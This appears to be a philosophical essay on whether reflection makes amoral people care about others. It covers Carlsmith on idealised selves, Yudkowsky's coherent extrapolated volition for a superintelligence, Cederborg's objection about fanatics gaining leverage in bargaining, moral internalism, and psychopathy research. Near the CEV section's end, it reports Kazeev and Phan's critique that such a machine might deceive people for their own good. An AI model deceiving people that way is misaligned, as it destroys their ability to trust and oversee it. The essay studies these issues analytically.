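If we idealised everyone by the same procedure, such as giving them full information, the resulting beings would hardly be human. Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with tiny mirrored machines. Galaxy Joe says that this is a little like happiness, though probably not conscious, and that he can't explain it to anyone with a human brain. Carlsmith would rather have a world of happy puppies. He can't tell whether galaxy Joe has discovered something precious or become an alien. And if Hume was right that no one can work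 out what to want from facts alone, full information won't settle a conflict between two final aims.

We might instead let each person's present attitudes determine the procedure. But Patrick may have no settled view about how to reflect, or he may favour a procedure that protects his ignorance. He could also be wrong about how to reflect and have no way to correct the mistake.

The remaining option is to use whatever procedure an idealised Patrick would choose, but this is circular because we have to idealise him before we can ask. Some procedures would lead Patrick to approve of them, but that is easy to achieve. Someone who brainwashed him into loving paperclips could also make him grateful for the brainwashing. We could have more copies of Patrick check each step for longer, but Carlsmith finds no natural place to stop adding copies and time.

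### The same arguments in a different order

Even a fixed procedure can give more than one answer. Suppose Patrick's concern for the prisoners is 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, and he will hear two arguments.

One argument is a former prisoner's account of his winter in the cells, which raises Patrick's concern to 9 as long as he trusts his pity. The other is that pity is left over from life in small tribes and charities now exploit it, so a sensible man ignores it. If Patrick's concern is below 7, this convinces him, so he stops trusting his pity and his concern falls to 1. If his concern is 7 or more, he answers that selfishness evolved too, and that the prisoner's pain matters wherever pity came from.

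| Order | At the start | After one argument | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prisoner's account, then the argument against pity | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| The argument against pity, then the prisoner's account | 5 | 1 | 1 |

In the second case, the prisoner's account still makes Patrick feel pity, but he now regards the feeling as a trick. Hearing the two arguments again, in either order, leaves the caring Patrick at 9 and the uncaring one at 1, so both results are stable. The two have the same information and started with the same values, but each thinks the other went wrong at the beginning.

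Hearing both arguments at once wouldn't remove the difficulty, because Patrick would still have to decide how far to trust his pity while weighing them. Carlsmith suggests that we may have to tolerate some indeterminacy. A person's possible idealised selves could disagree about a great deal and still agree on some things. Carlsmith is confident, for instance, that hardly any of his would want to eat as many bricks as possible. This is reasonable, but Patrick's idealised selves disagree about what Virginia asked him to do.

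### The book that makes people selfish

Reflection can also make a good person worse. Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods and no direct errors of logic. Suppose Virginia learns that it would have this effect on her. If full information includes the novel, her idealised self has read it and cares only about herself. Virginia would now call this brainwashing, although after reading the book she would say it had shown her a better way to live.

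One test of a method of persuasion is whether it would have worked with any message. A speaker who can convince anyone of anything is suspect for this reason. But most people would have loved a different home town if they had grown up there, and they don't usually think this discredits their love for their own. The test also fails to catch the novel, which may persuade only because of its content.

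Patrick could make the same complaint about visiting the prison. He knows that he might come out caring about the prisoners and pleased to have changed, but while he is still selfish and deciding whether to go, he may see the visit as Virginia sees the novel. An idealising subjectivist who wants to include the visit and leave out the novel needs a reason that doesn't assume that kindness is better than selfishness.

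One reader of Carlsmith's critique observed that people with firm convictions have more to lose from open-ended reflection than people who are unsure what they value. Virginia could therefore sensibly refuse to read the novel, while an undecided Patrick has less to fear from visiting the prison. But if Patrick is sure of his selfishness, he could refuse to visit for the same reason.

### Choosing what to become

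Carlsmith calls his last problem passivity. Imagine a woman who believes that something is good if she would think it good with full information. She then gets full information and asks whether pleasure is good. By her theory, it is good if she thinks so. But to decide what she thinks, she can only ask what she would think with full information, which she already has. She was relying on her ideal self for the answer, but she is now that self and still has to make up her mind.

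Carlsmith also describes a friend who was distressed by the thought that his idealised self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend could reject that self. Even if the friend would become cruel under certain conditions, he would still have to decide how to respond to that fact. Similarly, if an informed version of Patrick would care about the prisoners, Patrick can consider that version's advice and still decline it.

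Carlsmith admits that he has no full account of how such a choice could avoid being arbitrary. He thinks it differs from picking between two identical tins of soup, because the person choosing isn't indifferent. He concludes that people can't discover all their values by working out what they would want under better conditions. They have to choose some of them, and in doing so they partly decide who they will become.

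## Coherent extrapolated volition

An idealised Patrick might still want to stay at home while an idealised Virginia wants him to help. This disagreement becomes a practical problem if someone builds a machine powerful enough to shape everyone's future, because the machine has to act on somebody's wishes. Yudkowsky (2004) proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), in which the machine acts on what people would want after a certain kind of reflection, to the extent that their wishes would then agree.

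### Why not write down some good principles?

Yudkowsky worried that programmers who built a few moral principles into a superintelligence might choose the wrong ones, and that the mistake might be impossible to correct. People once thought slavery was normal, and he expected some present custom to look just as bad to our descendants. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an encyclopedia page he helped write, gives the example of ancient Greeks who program a superintelligence to value glorious deaths in battle. He wanted a procedure that would have corrected even the Greeks' mistakes.

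Yudkowsky also wanted a proposal that enemies could accept. He imagines unusually cautious al-Qaeda programmers asking what advice they would give an atheist American Jew who was building a superintelligent AI. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless. But they might persuade him to distrust his present opinions and have the AI work out what he and everyone else would want if they knew more, which is the same advice the American would give them.

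CEV was only a starting point. The machine would first find out what humanity would want it to become, which might be a different machine, a constitution, or no machine.

### Extrapolating one person

Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* gives a simple example of extrapolating someone's volition. A friend asks you for orange juice from the refrigerator, but you find only lemonade. You bring her the lemonade because you think she would want it if she knew what was there.

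Yudkowsky proposes that the machine should work out what we would want if four main conditions held: we knew more, thought faster, were "more the people we wished we were", and had spent longer growing up together.

Knowing more works as it does in the juice example. Thinking faster includes thinking better. For example, a man building an elaborate contraption of ropes and sticks to reach a banana might see a much simpler way after another week's thought. Knowing more and thinking faster would make the moss-cataloguer better at finding moss, but they need not make him care about anyone.

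To explain the third condition, Yudkowsky imagines that Fred has decided to kill Steve. Fred says his reason is that Steve hurts people, but his real motive is hatred. He believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to outgrow it. With less hatred he would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky doesn't count the murder as part of Fred's volition. In Frankfurt's terms, this condition gives weight to second-order desires. It would help the Patrick who wishes he were different. A wanton has no such wish, and a cruel man who is proud of his cruelty might wish he had fewer scruples.

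Yudkowsky's last condition is that the machine should predict how people would influence one another as they matured, rather than what each would conclude alone. This includes whatever in social life makes people nicer. The selfish Patrick might spend those imagined years with people like Virginia and grow fond of them, but people like Patrick could also influence Virginia.

People's own wishes would also guide the extrapolation. Yudkowsky saw that this could become circular, because people need some idea of wisdom before they can work out what they would mean by "wise" if they were wiser. He suggested starting with knowledge and clearer thinking, and then letting the improved person choose the next step. Even so, whether Patrick ends up caring could depend on which arguments he meets first.

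### From one person to everyone

If two people want juice and you can bring only one kind, Arbital suggests bringing something they both like. If there is no such juice, you might find one that one of them likes and the other doesn't mind, and toss a coin to decide who gets their way. With billions of people, the machine would act where their extrapolated wishes agree and mostly leave other things alone. Nearly everyone would want it to stop a rogue machine from turning them into paperclips, but they would disagree about pizza toppings, so it should leave those to them. LessWrong, an online forum, quotes Yudkowsky's explanation that "coherent" means the machine should act only on the parts of people's volitions that fit together, not that all of them will.

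Yudkowsky wanted agreement to count for more when people wanted something strongly, and for less when their wishes were muddled or hard to predict. A wish is muddled if it contradicts itself, as when a man would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. Yudkowsky called unpredictability "spread". If the machine can only predict a 30 per cent chance that someone will want a banana tomorrow, that person's volition has a lot of spread. Unlike in a simple majority vote, a weak, muddled preference of 60 per cent of humanity might therefore lose to a strong, clear preference of 10 per cent.

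This favors the prisoners, because the moss-cataloguer doesn't care whether they go free. A fairly small number of people like Virginia could therefore outweigh him and millions like him. He would be an obstacle only if he wanted something that conflicted with their freedom, such as the land under a new wing of the prison.

Preventing something would also take less agreement than bringing it about. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thought the machine shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but should probably stop us from destroying the cheesecake we have. If people's wishes were too chaotic to predict, the machine should shut down or call a programmer instead of guessing.

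He gave no formula for any of this, and he had doubts about the rules before he published them. He worried that if changing the procedure required a compromise, people might never get rid of a bad procedure. He therefore came to think of the rules as suggestions for a pleasant future society, and thought they might or might not belong in the machine's first instructions.

Yudkowsky had some reasons to expect agreement. People often disagree because one of them has the facts wrong. He also thought hatreds tend to cancel out, as when the two sides in Belfast wanted opposite things, while goodwill toward everyone, like that of Gandhi and Martin Luther King, could add up. But selfish people can also agree on something that harms someone else.

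### The "selfish bastards" problem

According to Arbital, extrapolation would not make every possible mind good, and Clippy would go on making paperclips. CEV extrapolates only humans, so it depends on enough of them being unlike Clippy.

Yudkowsky considered a case in which only 20 per cent of people would care about others after extrapolation. The other 80 per cent wouldn't vote to harm themselves, but they might let anyone with a computer create and torture conscious beings. None of the voters would be among the victims, so only the caring 20 per cent would object. The majority could also take away the minority's votes or make sure that the minority grew up selfish. Yudkowsky called this "a real possibility."

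Most of the 80 per cent wouldn't have to be cruel. The selfish Patrick might only want to do as he likes with his own computer. The beings inside it would be in an even worse position than the prisoners, since they have nothing to offer him and can't complain because they don't exist yet.

In 2004 Yudkowsky replied that anyone who thinks people are rotten must be comparing them with something better. That idea came from a human mind, and extrapolation is a way of looking for it there. But the person who has the idea may belong to the 20 per cent.

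He also refused to adjust the procedure to rule out the bad result, because he thought programmers who did this would be taking over the world. They could appoint a Last Judge, who could look at the result and stop the machine but not change the result. If the first attempt failed, they might start again from, say, an idealised human with a push towards altruism, but he would allow them only about three tries.

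### The staged remedy

In Arbital's later version of the problem, 90 per cent of people favour a world in which they can own artificial people as slaves. Fred pays for the project, Grace works on it and Evelyn has decided not to oppose it, and all three would hate this outcome. Their usual reasons for sharing control with everyone else no longer apply. Fairness to the 90 per cent would be unfair to the slaves, and Fred and Grace never needed the support of the 90 per cent. They also can't defer to the majority's judgment as better than their own, because by their own standards it isn't, even after ideal reflection.

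Arbital proposes that the machine proceed in stages:

1. It works out what everyone's extrapolated volitions agree on.
2. It extrapolates the contributors alone, giving more weight to those who contributed more. Their joint volition votes yes or no on the first result but can't amend it.
3. If the vote is yes, the machine acts on the first result.
4. If the vote is no, it extrapolates everyone again, but drops the parts that would ignore other people's wishes and welfare if they had unchecked power.
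5. The contributors' volition votes on this second result. If the vote is yes, the machine acts on it, and otherwise it shuts down safely.

The extrapolated people mustn't take the votes into account, or they might adjust their wishes to pass. The contributors' volition must decide only whether the result is too horrible to allow, and mustn't vote no in the hope of getting something it likes better.

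The fourth stage is much like offering everyone the ring that made Glaucon's shepherd invisible. The selfish Patrick and the cruel Patrick both fail. Even Gauthier's constrained maximiser could fail, since with unchecked power he would need nobody's cooperation. The moss-cataloguer fails without wishing anyone harm. Arbital describes dropping parts of people's decision-making, so for the Patrick who loves his sister, the part that concerns her might be kept and the rest dropped.

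None of these men becomes any better. The extrapolated Patrick has had all the facts, all the arguments and years of Virginia's company, and he still doesn't care, so the machine stops counting his wishes. The remedy is meant to get a good result without the people who may stay amoral even after the best reflection anyone can devise. Patrick might do quite well, since the people whose wishes still count care what happens to him.

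### Does the filter assume the morality it was meant to find?

Yudkowsky didn't want programmers to decide what was right. But a programmer who tells the machine to drop people's indifference to others has already decided that concern for others matters, which is what Virginia and Patrick disagree about.

Arbital defends the filter as poetic justice. Patrick might complain that the contributors have ignored his wishes. But if the powerful may ignore other people, the contributors may ignore him, and if the powerful may not, he can hardly demand a share of power so that he can ignore others.

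This is a good answer to Patrick, but Virginia could still object on his behalf. She may think that everyone should have a say, including people who wouldn't give her one, just as many democracies let people vote for parties that would abolish elections. The cruel Patrick could also propose his own filter, which would exclude anyone who would show mercy if they had unchecked power. The merciful could complain about his filter without contradicting themselves, whereas he can't complain about Arbital's without contradicting himself. But this difference matters only to someone who already thinks that people should be able to justify themselves to one another.

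So the filter assumes some morality, but not much. It leaves open what the people who care about others should do with the future, and they may disagree about a great deal. Relying on the contributors' vote requires a larger assumption. The vote protects the artificial slaves only if the extrapolated contributors are kinder than everyone else, and paying for a superintelligence isn't much evidence of kindness. If Fred and Grace are secretly like Patrick, they will approve the first result and the machine will never use the filter.

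### Cederborg's objection

The machine also needs a way to settle conflicts between people who do have a say. Arbital suggested something like Bostrom's parliament, in which delegates for different people bargain over what the machine will do. A small group that cared intensely about animals could then concentrate its influence on protecting them, even if most people hardly cared. In Bostrom's version, the delegates bargain as though, if they failed to agree, a vote drawn at random would decide everything, giving each person a small chance of becoming dictator.

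Thomas Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, pointed out that this gives extra power to people who want others to suffer. He imagines a few fanatics who sincerely believe that heretics deserve the worst possible punishment. Yudkowsky later put the problem in numbers. Suppose 99 per cent of people would use the dictator's power to give everyone a gain of 1, and the other 1 per cent would impose a loss of 100 on everyone else. If the talks fail, an ordinary person can expect:

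0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = 0.99 − 1 = −0.01

This is slightly worse than getting nothing, so an ordinary person's delegate should accept a deal that gives the fanatics the whole future and everyone else nothing, as long as the fanatics don't make the others suffer.

The result depends on what the 1 per cent would do with the power:

| What the 1 per cent would give each other person | What an ordinary person can expect if talks fail |
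|---|---|
| A gain of 1, like everyone else | 1 |
| Nothing | 0.99 |
| A loss of 100 | −0.01 |
| A loss of 1,000 | −9.01 |

If the 1 per cent were all like the moss-cataloguer, who would leave other people with nothing, they could bargain for only about a hundredth of what the others would otherwise have. Fanatics who really would impose a loss of 1,000 could get the others to agree to a good deal of suffering, because a certain loss of 9 is better than the risk of losing 1,000. A smaller group would need a worse threat, but Cederborg thinks a clever enough AI could always come up with one. One reviewer of his post thought the problem could arise with five people choosing between cake and spanking, if one of them was a sadist.

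In a 2023 note on the CEV page, Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason not to use a random dictator as the baseline for bargaining. He wrote that anyone who couldn't reliably spot the problem, possibly including himself, was "not reliably smart enough to implement CEV". He added that unenhanced humans probably shouldn't have tried to implement it anyway. Cederborg says that nobody noticed the flaw for more than a decade, and that a successful implementation would have been far worse than extinction.

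His objection defeats that way of bargaining, but not every way of combining wishes. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* (2013), a discussion thread, a reader suggested that a theorem of John Harsanyi's was more relevant to CEV than Kenneth Arrow's result about the limits of voting. Harsanyi showed that, under certain conditions, a rational group must rank its options by a weighted sum of its members' utilities. If everyone has equal weight, one fanatic among a hundred people would have to gain more than 9,900 units of utility to justify a loss of 100 for each of the other ninety-nine. But someone still has to choose the weights and decide how to compare the fanatic's pleasure with the others' pain.

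Cederborg would instead give each person some control over which wishes about her the machine counts. The machine would ignore a wish about Virginia unless the wish showed concern for her well-being or she agreed to let it count. This would remove the threat from the fanatics, unless they persuaded the machine that they were punishing her for the good of her soul. The rule would protect her less from people who are indifferent to her. If the moss-cataloguer wants to flood the valley where she lives because moss grows well in damp places, the machine could still count his wish, because it is about moss and not about her. The rule is also the kind of built-in right that Yudkowsky refused to write in 2004, when he said that if he listed ten rights he would get at least three wrong.

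### Whose wishes, and what if they don't agree?

Yudkowsky accepted that extrapolation might show that humanity doesn't want anything in particular. The machine should then fail safely, he argued, because programmers who forced it to find an answer would be answering a different question. According to Arbital, total failure would more likely mean that someone had defined extrapolation badly. A man who prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms and mushrooms to onions still doesn't want poison on his pizza, so a machine could help him. This argument is convincing for dangers that everyone shares, but it offers less to the prisoners, because their jailers may want to keep them imprisoned. *Positive Alignment* (2026) proposes that AI support human flourishing without assuming that flourishing has one coherent endpoint.

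Arbital would extrapolate everyone now alive. It leaves out other mammals because their extrapolated wishes might be appalling, and because humans who would care about animals on reflection can represent their interests. The contributors could use much the same argument to justify extrapolating only themselves and relying on their own concern for everyone else. Arbital recognises this and gives political reasons for including everyone alive. Living people can protest or withdraw their support if they are left out, and "everyone alive" is a simple group to agree on.

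The political argument doesn't cover babies or tribes who have never heard of AI. Arbital includes them mainly because it would be unkind to leave them out, and because they will live in the future the machine makes. One reader objected that other people would want to count the dead or future generations, or to weight people by their present influence. Equal weights would also greatly reduce the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs. If the aim is to avoid a fight, they may expect more than one vote each. Equal weights are easier to defend as fair, but fairness is another moral idea the programmers have put in.

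### The temptation to look

If the ancient Greeks had built a machine to carry out their extrapolated volition, they might have looked at its plans and overruled it because the plans included no glorious deaths. If they had refused on principle to look, a programming error might have led the machine to turn them into paperclips. Arbital suggests letting one person look at the plans and answer only yes or no, perhaps in a room full of explosives that go off if the answer is no, so that nobody else learns what the plans were.

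It is hard to know how much to trust that person's horror. Yudkowsky notes that many Americans in 1800 would have been horrified by America in 2000, and that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. The contributors' vote in the staged remedy is better in this respect, because the voters are also extrapolated and have presumably outgrown some of their prejudices, but it would not catch a mistake in the extrapolation itself.

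### Where the proposal stands now

Arbital says that CEV is much too difficult for a first attempt at superintelligence, and suggests that people might agree to build it after a more limited AI had removed the immediate danger. In *Aligned to whom?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call CEV "our own stab" at the question of whose values a superintelligence should serve. They would still extrapolate the volition of all living humans, because that is the obvious group for people to agree on. But they think the question is a distraction at present, because nobody can reliably give an AI any particular goal. They want governments to halt the development of superintelligence.

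Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, object that CEV is "volitional all the way down". Whatever idealised humanity wanted would be correct, so the machine would deceive people for their own good if idealised humanity approved. They would instead hold AI to fixed standards of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and let it adapt to people's differing values only within those limits. They argue that almost any goal is easier to achieve when people have accurate information and can rely on predictable rules, and that researchers can already test for much of this without extrapolating anyone's volition.

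These standards would stop an AI from lying to the prisoners but wouldn't make it care about them. Kazeev and Phan say their standards are objective about means, not ends. The moss-cataloguer could meet all four, since he is competent, keeps accurate records, tells the truth and has never broken the law.

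## Does understanding morality bring concern for others?

Most proposals for reforming an amoral man would improve his understanding of morality. Patrick would know more about morality after following Gewirth's proof or advancing through Kohlberg's stages. Whether he would also care more about the prisoners depends on the connection between moral judgment and motivation.

Judgment internalism is the view that sincerely judging an act right necessarily brings some motivation to do it. Externalists deny this and think a judgment motivates people only with the help of something else, such as sympathy or a wish to be good, which most people have but someone might lack.

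If internalists are right, a teacher who got Patrick to make real moral judgments would also have given him some motivation to act on them. That motivation might be weak, because internalists don't say how strong it has to be, and they allow that greed can outweigh it or depression defeat it. It also might not be concern for others, since a person can feel he ought to help people without caring what happens to them. If externalists are right, Patrick could learn everything the teacher knows about morality and still lack that concern.

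### Does Patrick mean what he says?

One argument for internalism is that people's motives usually change when their moral opinions do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Michael Smith's version, in which a woman who pickets an abortion clinic loses an argument and decides that abortion is permissible. We expect her to stop picketing. Internalists can explain this easily, but so can externalists, if most people want to do right or feel sympathy for others. David Brink calls such motives deep facts about human beings, though not universal ones.

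Patrick seems to be a counterexample to internalism, since he judges that he ought to help but has no inclination to. The standard reply comes from R. M. Hare, who said that some people use moral words in an "inverted commas" sense. An unrepentant criminal who wants a lighter sentence may tell the judge that what he did was wrong, meaning only that other people call it wrong. An anthropologist can likewise say that an act is taboo without disapproving of it. On this view, when Patrick says he ought to help, he is reporting what people like Virginia think rather than making that judgment himself.

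Externalists answer that we can easily imagine someone who means what he says about morality but doesn't care about it. Suppose Patrick is such a person, and he tells Virginia that everyone in the county, including her, is wrong about the death penalty, and gives good arguments. If he were only reporting other people's opinions, it is hard to say whose they would be. The encyclopedia also describes a woman who spends twenty years helping the sick and poor because she thinks she ought to. She then decides she has done enough and loses all motivation, though she still thinks she ought to continue. She isn't depressed, and she hasn't forgotten what "ought" means.

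Some internalists have weakened their view to allow for her. They say a judgment can count as moral if her earlier judgments moved her, or if such judgments usually move people in her community. This may be a good account of moral language, but it doesn't help a teacher, because Patrick could understand morality perfectly and never be moved by his own judgments, as long as other people are moved by theirs. In Smith's version, moral judgments motivate people who are practically rational. Adina Roskies objects that this is true but trivial if being practically rational just means wanting to do what one judges best.

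Asking ordinary people doesn't settle the dispute. In one study, participants read about a man who says that smoking marijuana is wrong but smokes it without guilt and doesn't mind when others do. Most concluded that he doesn't really think it is wrong. But when Shaun Nichols asked students about a psychopathic killer who says he knows that hurting people is wrong but doesn't care, most said that the killer does understand that it is wrong. *In the Thick of Moral Motivation* argues that the two sides use different ideas of belief, thin and thick. Roughly, thin belief is taking something to be true, while thick belief also involves some emotional commitment to it. Patrick would then have the thin belief but not the thick one.

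This seems right, so internalists can't help Patrick by winning the argument about what "moral judgment" means. If only someone who is moved can make a real moral judgment, then Patrick has never made one, and we have to ask what would enable him to. Some philosophers, including John McDowell, say he would have to see the situation as a virtuous person sees it, and that anyone who saw it that way would be moved. But we need evidence that Patrick doesn't see it that way, other than his not being moved. Psychologists have looked for such evidence in psychopaths.

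### What psychopathy is

Psychopathy is a combination of personality traits and behaviour that includes superficial charm, dishonesty, lack of guilt, callousness and poor impulse control. The usual measure in prisons is the Hare Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (its author, Robert Hare, is not the philosopher R. M. Hare). A trained assessor interviews the prisoner, reads his file and scores him 0, 1 or 2 on each of 20 items. Assessors commonly count a man as a psychopath if he scores at least 25 or 30 out of 40.

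A man could score 30, and so count as a psychopath, with full marks on fifteen items and 0 on the other five, including callousness and lack of remorse. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that someone resembles Patrick. *Moral identity in psychopathy* (2010) also notes that current research treats psychopathic traits as a continuum across the whole population, so psychopathy doesn't begin at a particular score.

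Some researchers doubt that the diagnosis of psychopathy is useful at all. Larsen (2025) writes in *Psychopathy Unmasked* that psychopaths are not meaningfully more violent than other offenders and do not reliably lack empathy. Larsen and colleagues put the first point more mildly in a 2025 review, summarised in Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?*, saying that checklist scores are at best moderately correlated with outcomes such as reoffending. The link with violence matters less to Virginia than to parole boards, since a man may be indifferent to others without being violent.

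The claim about empathy matters more here. The 2025 review covered 66 studies with 5,711 participants. Of the 1,672 results on empathy, only 182, about 11 per cent, were statistically significant. This count is a crude measure, because a small study can easily miss a real difference. But the larger, more sensitive studies found even fewer differences than the rest.

Many of these studies asked people to name the emotion on a face or to describe their own empathy on a questionnaire. But people can recognise fear without being troubled by it, and they can lie about their empathy. The review is therefore good evidence that psychopaths can usually tell what other people feel, but weaker evidence that they care.

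### Do psychopaths know right from wrong?

Children as young as three distinguish what psychologists call conventional wrongs from moral ones. They say that talking in class would be all right if the teacher allowed it, but that hitting another child would still be wrong. In 1995 James Blair tested whether ten psychopaths and ten other offenders in British secure hospitals drew this distinction. The other offenders did, but the psychopaths largely did not.

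Blair expected psychopaths to treat hitting like talking in class, as wrong only if an authority forbids it. Instead, as *Psychopaths and blame* explains, they tended to say that every act would be wrong even if an authority allowed it. He suggested that they were trying to look reformed. If so, his result doesn't show whether they could tell moral wrongs from mere rule-breaking, because someone hoping for release has a good reason to condemn everything.

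In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012), Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl tried to remove the incentive to condemn everything to make a good impression. They told 109 prisoners that half the acts on a list were moral wrongs and asked them to say which. Total psychopathy scores did not predict the prisoners' accuracy, though IQ and some components of psychopathy did. *Moral/conventional transgression distinction and psychopathy in conduct disordered adolescent offenders* (2010) compared 45 boys with high psychopathy scores, 31 with medium scores and 39 with low ones, and found no difference in their ability to distinguish moral from conventional transgressions under normal rules. These studies are larger than Blair's, and they leave little reason to think that psychopaths in general can't make this distinction.

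*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants in total. Some used dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several, and others used questions like Kohlberg's. In the table, 0 would mean that psychopathy was unrelated to moral judgment, and 1 that the two were perfectly correlated.

| Studies | Samples | Correlation between psychopathy and unusual moral judgment |
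|---|---|---|
| All | 27 | 0.14 |
| Sacrificial dilemmas | 17 | 0.16 |
| Kohlberg's kind of question | 11 | 0.10 |
| Published | 20 | 0.18 |
| Unpublished | 7 | 0.03 |

A correlation of 0.14 means that psychopathy accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation in people's answers. The unpublished studies found almost no correlation, so the true figure may be lower, though the difference between published and unpublished studies could be due to chance. The sacrificial dilemmas are also a strange test of moral understanding, because Marshall and colleagues counted willingness to kill one person to save five as the unusual answer, and a utilitarian would call it the right one.

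In a separate analysis, people with more psychopathic traits gave less weight to whether anyone gets hurt (a correlation of −0.26) and to fairness (−0.17) when judging what is morally relevant. Perhaps they understand what harm is but don't think it matters so much. Marshall and colleagues say the simplest explanation of their main result may be that psychopaths understand morality but don't care to act on it. They also mention other explanations, including that invented dilemmas may be a poor guide to real life.

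*High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (2013) fits the simple explanation. In the study, 102 students read ten moral dilemmas and said whether each act was acceptable and whether they would do it. Students with more psychopathic traits were more willing to sacrifice someone, but no more likely to call it acceptable. That sounds a lot like Patrick, although these were students predicting their own behaviour.

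### Newer tests

In a 2020 review, Larsen and colleagues found no consistent evidence that psychopaths make worse moral judgments than other people. One objection, from a reply reproduced on the blog Ethical Psychology, is that they considered only traditional dilemmas. In these, a man who would push a stranger off a footbridge to save five others might do so because he cares a great deal about the five or because he doesn't mind killing the one.

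Newer studies separate these motives by varying whether the harmful act in a story does more good than harm, and whether a moral rule forbids or requires acting. Researchers compare the answers to estimate how much weight a person gives to consequences and to moral rules, and how strongly they simply prefer to do nothing. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of this work, reports that people with more psychopathic traits consistently give less weight to moral rules.

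In one of the studies, some American online workers judged whether they personally found an act acceptable, and others judged whether society would. This distinction is close to the one behind Hare's inverted commas. If psychopathic people only misunderstood society's standards, their psychopathy should affect both sets of answers equally. If they understood the standards and rejected them, it should affect only their own opinions. The results suggest some misunderstanding and some rejection.

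An internalist could welcome this result, because someone who knows that society forbids an act but personally finds it acceptable isn't an example of a person who judges an act wrong and doesn't care. The newer tests therefore make psychopaths a less clear counterexample to internalism than the meta-analysis did. But these tests don't suggest that a course in ethics would help much, since many psychopathic people already know a good deal about the standards they reject.

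*Moral identity in psychopathy* suggests that people with more psychopathic traits are also less likely to think of being moral as part of who they are. The study used a large online sample, and differences in moral judgment did not explain the result. This fits Augusto Blasi's view that people can understand morality without making it central to their identity.

### Missing feelings or missing reasons

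Nichols argues that psychopaths are a problem for moral rationalism. Many of them reason well about most things, and a three-year-old who reasons far worse can draw the distinction that Blair's psychopaths missed. Nichols concludes that psychopaths lack a normal emotional response to other people's suffering. A review published by IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, describes his example of rational Martians with different emotions from ours. They would not share our moral rules, but even if they appalled us, they would not be making an intellectual mistake. The same could be true of the moss-cataloguer.

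Nichols relied on Blair's result, which has not held up well, but his argument doesn't need it. If psychopaths can draw the distinction and still don't care, a failure of understanding is even less likely to explain their indifference. The philosopher Chris Zarpentine also argues against Smith's rationalism by citing psychopaths as possible examples of people who are rational and amoral.

Jeanette Kennett thinks the trouble lies in how psychopaths respond to reasons. Her paper *Autism, empathy and moral agency* compares them with autistic people, who are also supposed to lack empathy but are often highly conscientious. She suggests that autistic people, unlike psychopaths, care about acting for good reasons. Her later paper *Do psychopaths really threaten moral rationalism?* (2006) argues that the evidence is compatible with rationalism.

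The comparison with autism is doubtful, because empathy can mean either recognizing what someone feels or caring about it. Many autistic people have trouble telling what someone feels but are upset when they learn that the person is suffering. Psychopaths may recognize suffering without being upset by it. If so, autistic people have the concern that psychopaths lack, and we don't need a special respect for reasons to explain why autistic people behave better.

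Kennett has a stronger case in denying that psychopaths are models of rationality. Maibom (2005), in *Moral unreason*, argues that their practical reasoning is impaired, so a rationalist can explain their immorality as well as Nichols can. Many psychopaths plan badly for themselves as well as for others. In 1987 Joseph Newman and colleagues had prisoners play a card game in which the chance of winning fell steadily. Psychopaths kept playing for too long and lost more money than other prisoners. When the experimenters made everyone wait five seconds after each card, the psychopaths did as well as the rest.

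The pause gave the psychopaths a moment to reflect, and they used it to keep their winnings. This is some evidence that reflection can improve a psychopath's prudence, but nobody else stood to gain from the game, so it didn't test concern for others. The result also shows how much psychopaths differ from coherent eccentrics such as Gibbard's Caligula, who never acts on impulse. A psychopath who stays indifferent to others has not reflected ideally, so his indifference doesn't show that ideal reflection would fail to make him care.

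A rationalist can also accept that people need feelings to respond to moral reasons. Coates (2017), in *Moral Rationalism and Psychopathy*, thinks this is a better defence than blaming poor reasoning. He draws on Antonio Damasio's studies of people with damage to the ventromedial cortex, an area at the front of the brain. These patients do well on intelligence tests and can say what would be sensible, but often make disastrous decisions about their own lives. If people need feelings to respond even to reasons of self-interest, then needing feelings to respond to moral reasons doesn't show that morality lies outside reason.

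Roskies cites the same patients as evidence against internalism. They reason about moral problems at a normal level but often don't act on their conclusions, and emotionally charged pictures don't make their skin sweat slightly, as they do other people's. She takes this to mean that the patients make moral judgments without being moved by them. Her critics reply that the patients may be moved a little, or may no longer be making real moral judgments. Unlike some people injured as children, those injured as adults are rarely violent, but it isn't clear whether their moral judgments still restrain them or only their habits do.

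Nichols would say that Patrick makes no mistake of reasoning, while Coates could say that he fails to respond to a reason. The practical difference is small, because both accounts imply that his feelings need to change. Better reasoning might be enough only if Kennett or Maibom is right, but Newman's card players used their better reasoning to benefit themselves.

### What treatment has changed

In the late 1960s, a maximum-security hospital in Ontario began a therapeutic community in which patients were supposed to cure one another. They spent up to eighty hours a week in groups, examining their own motives and each other's, with little help from staff. Some took LSD, and some spent days naked together in a windowless room. Marnie Rice, Grant Harris and Catherine Cormier (1992) compared the men's outcomes over about ten years with those of similar offenders who had gone to prison instead.

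About a fifth of the treated men who were not psychopaths committed another violent offence, compared with about two-fifths of similar men who had gone to prison. Among psychopaths, about three-quarters of the treated men did so, compared with just over half of those who had gone to prison. Rice and her colleagues suggested that the treated psychopaths had learned to read other people's feelings and used this skill to exploit them.

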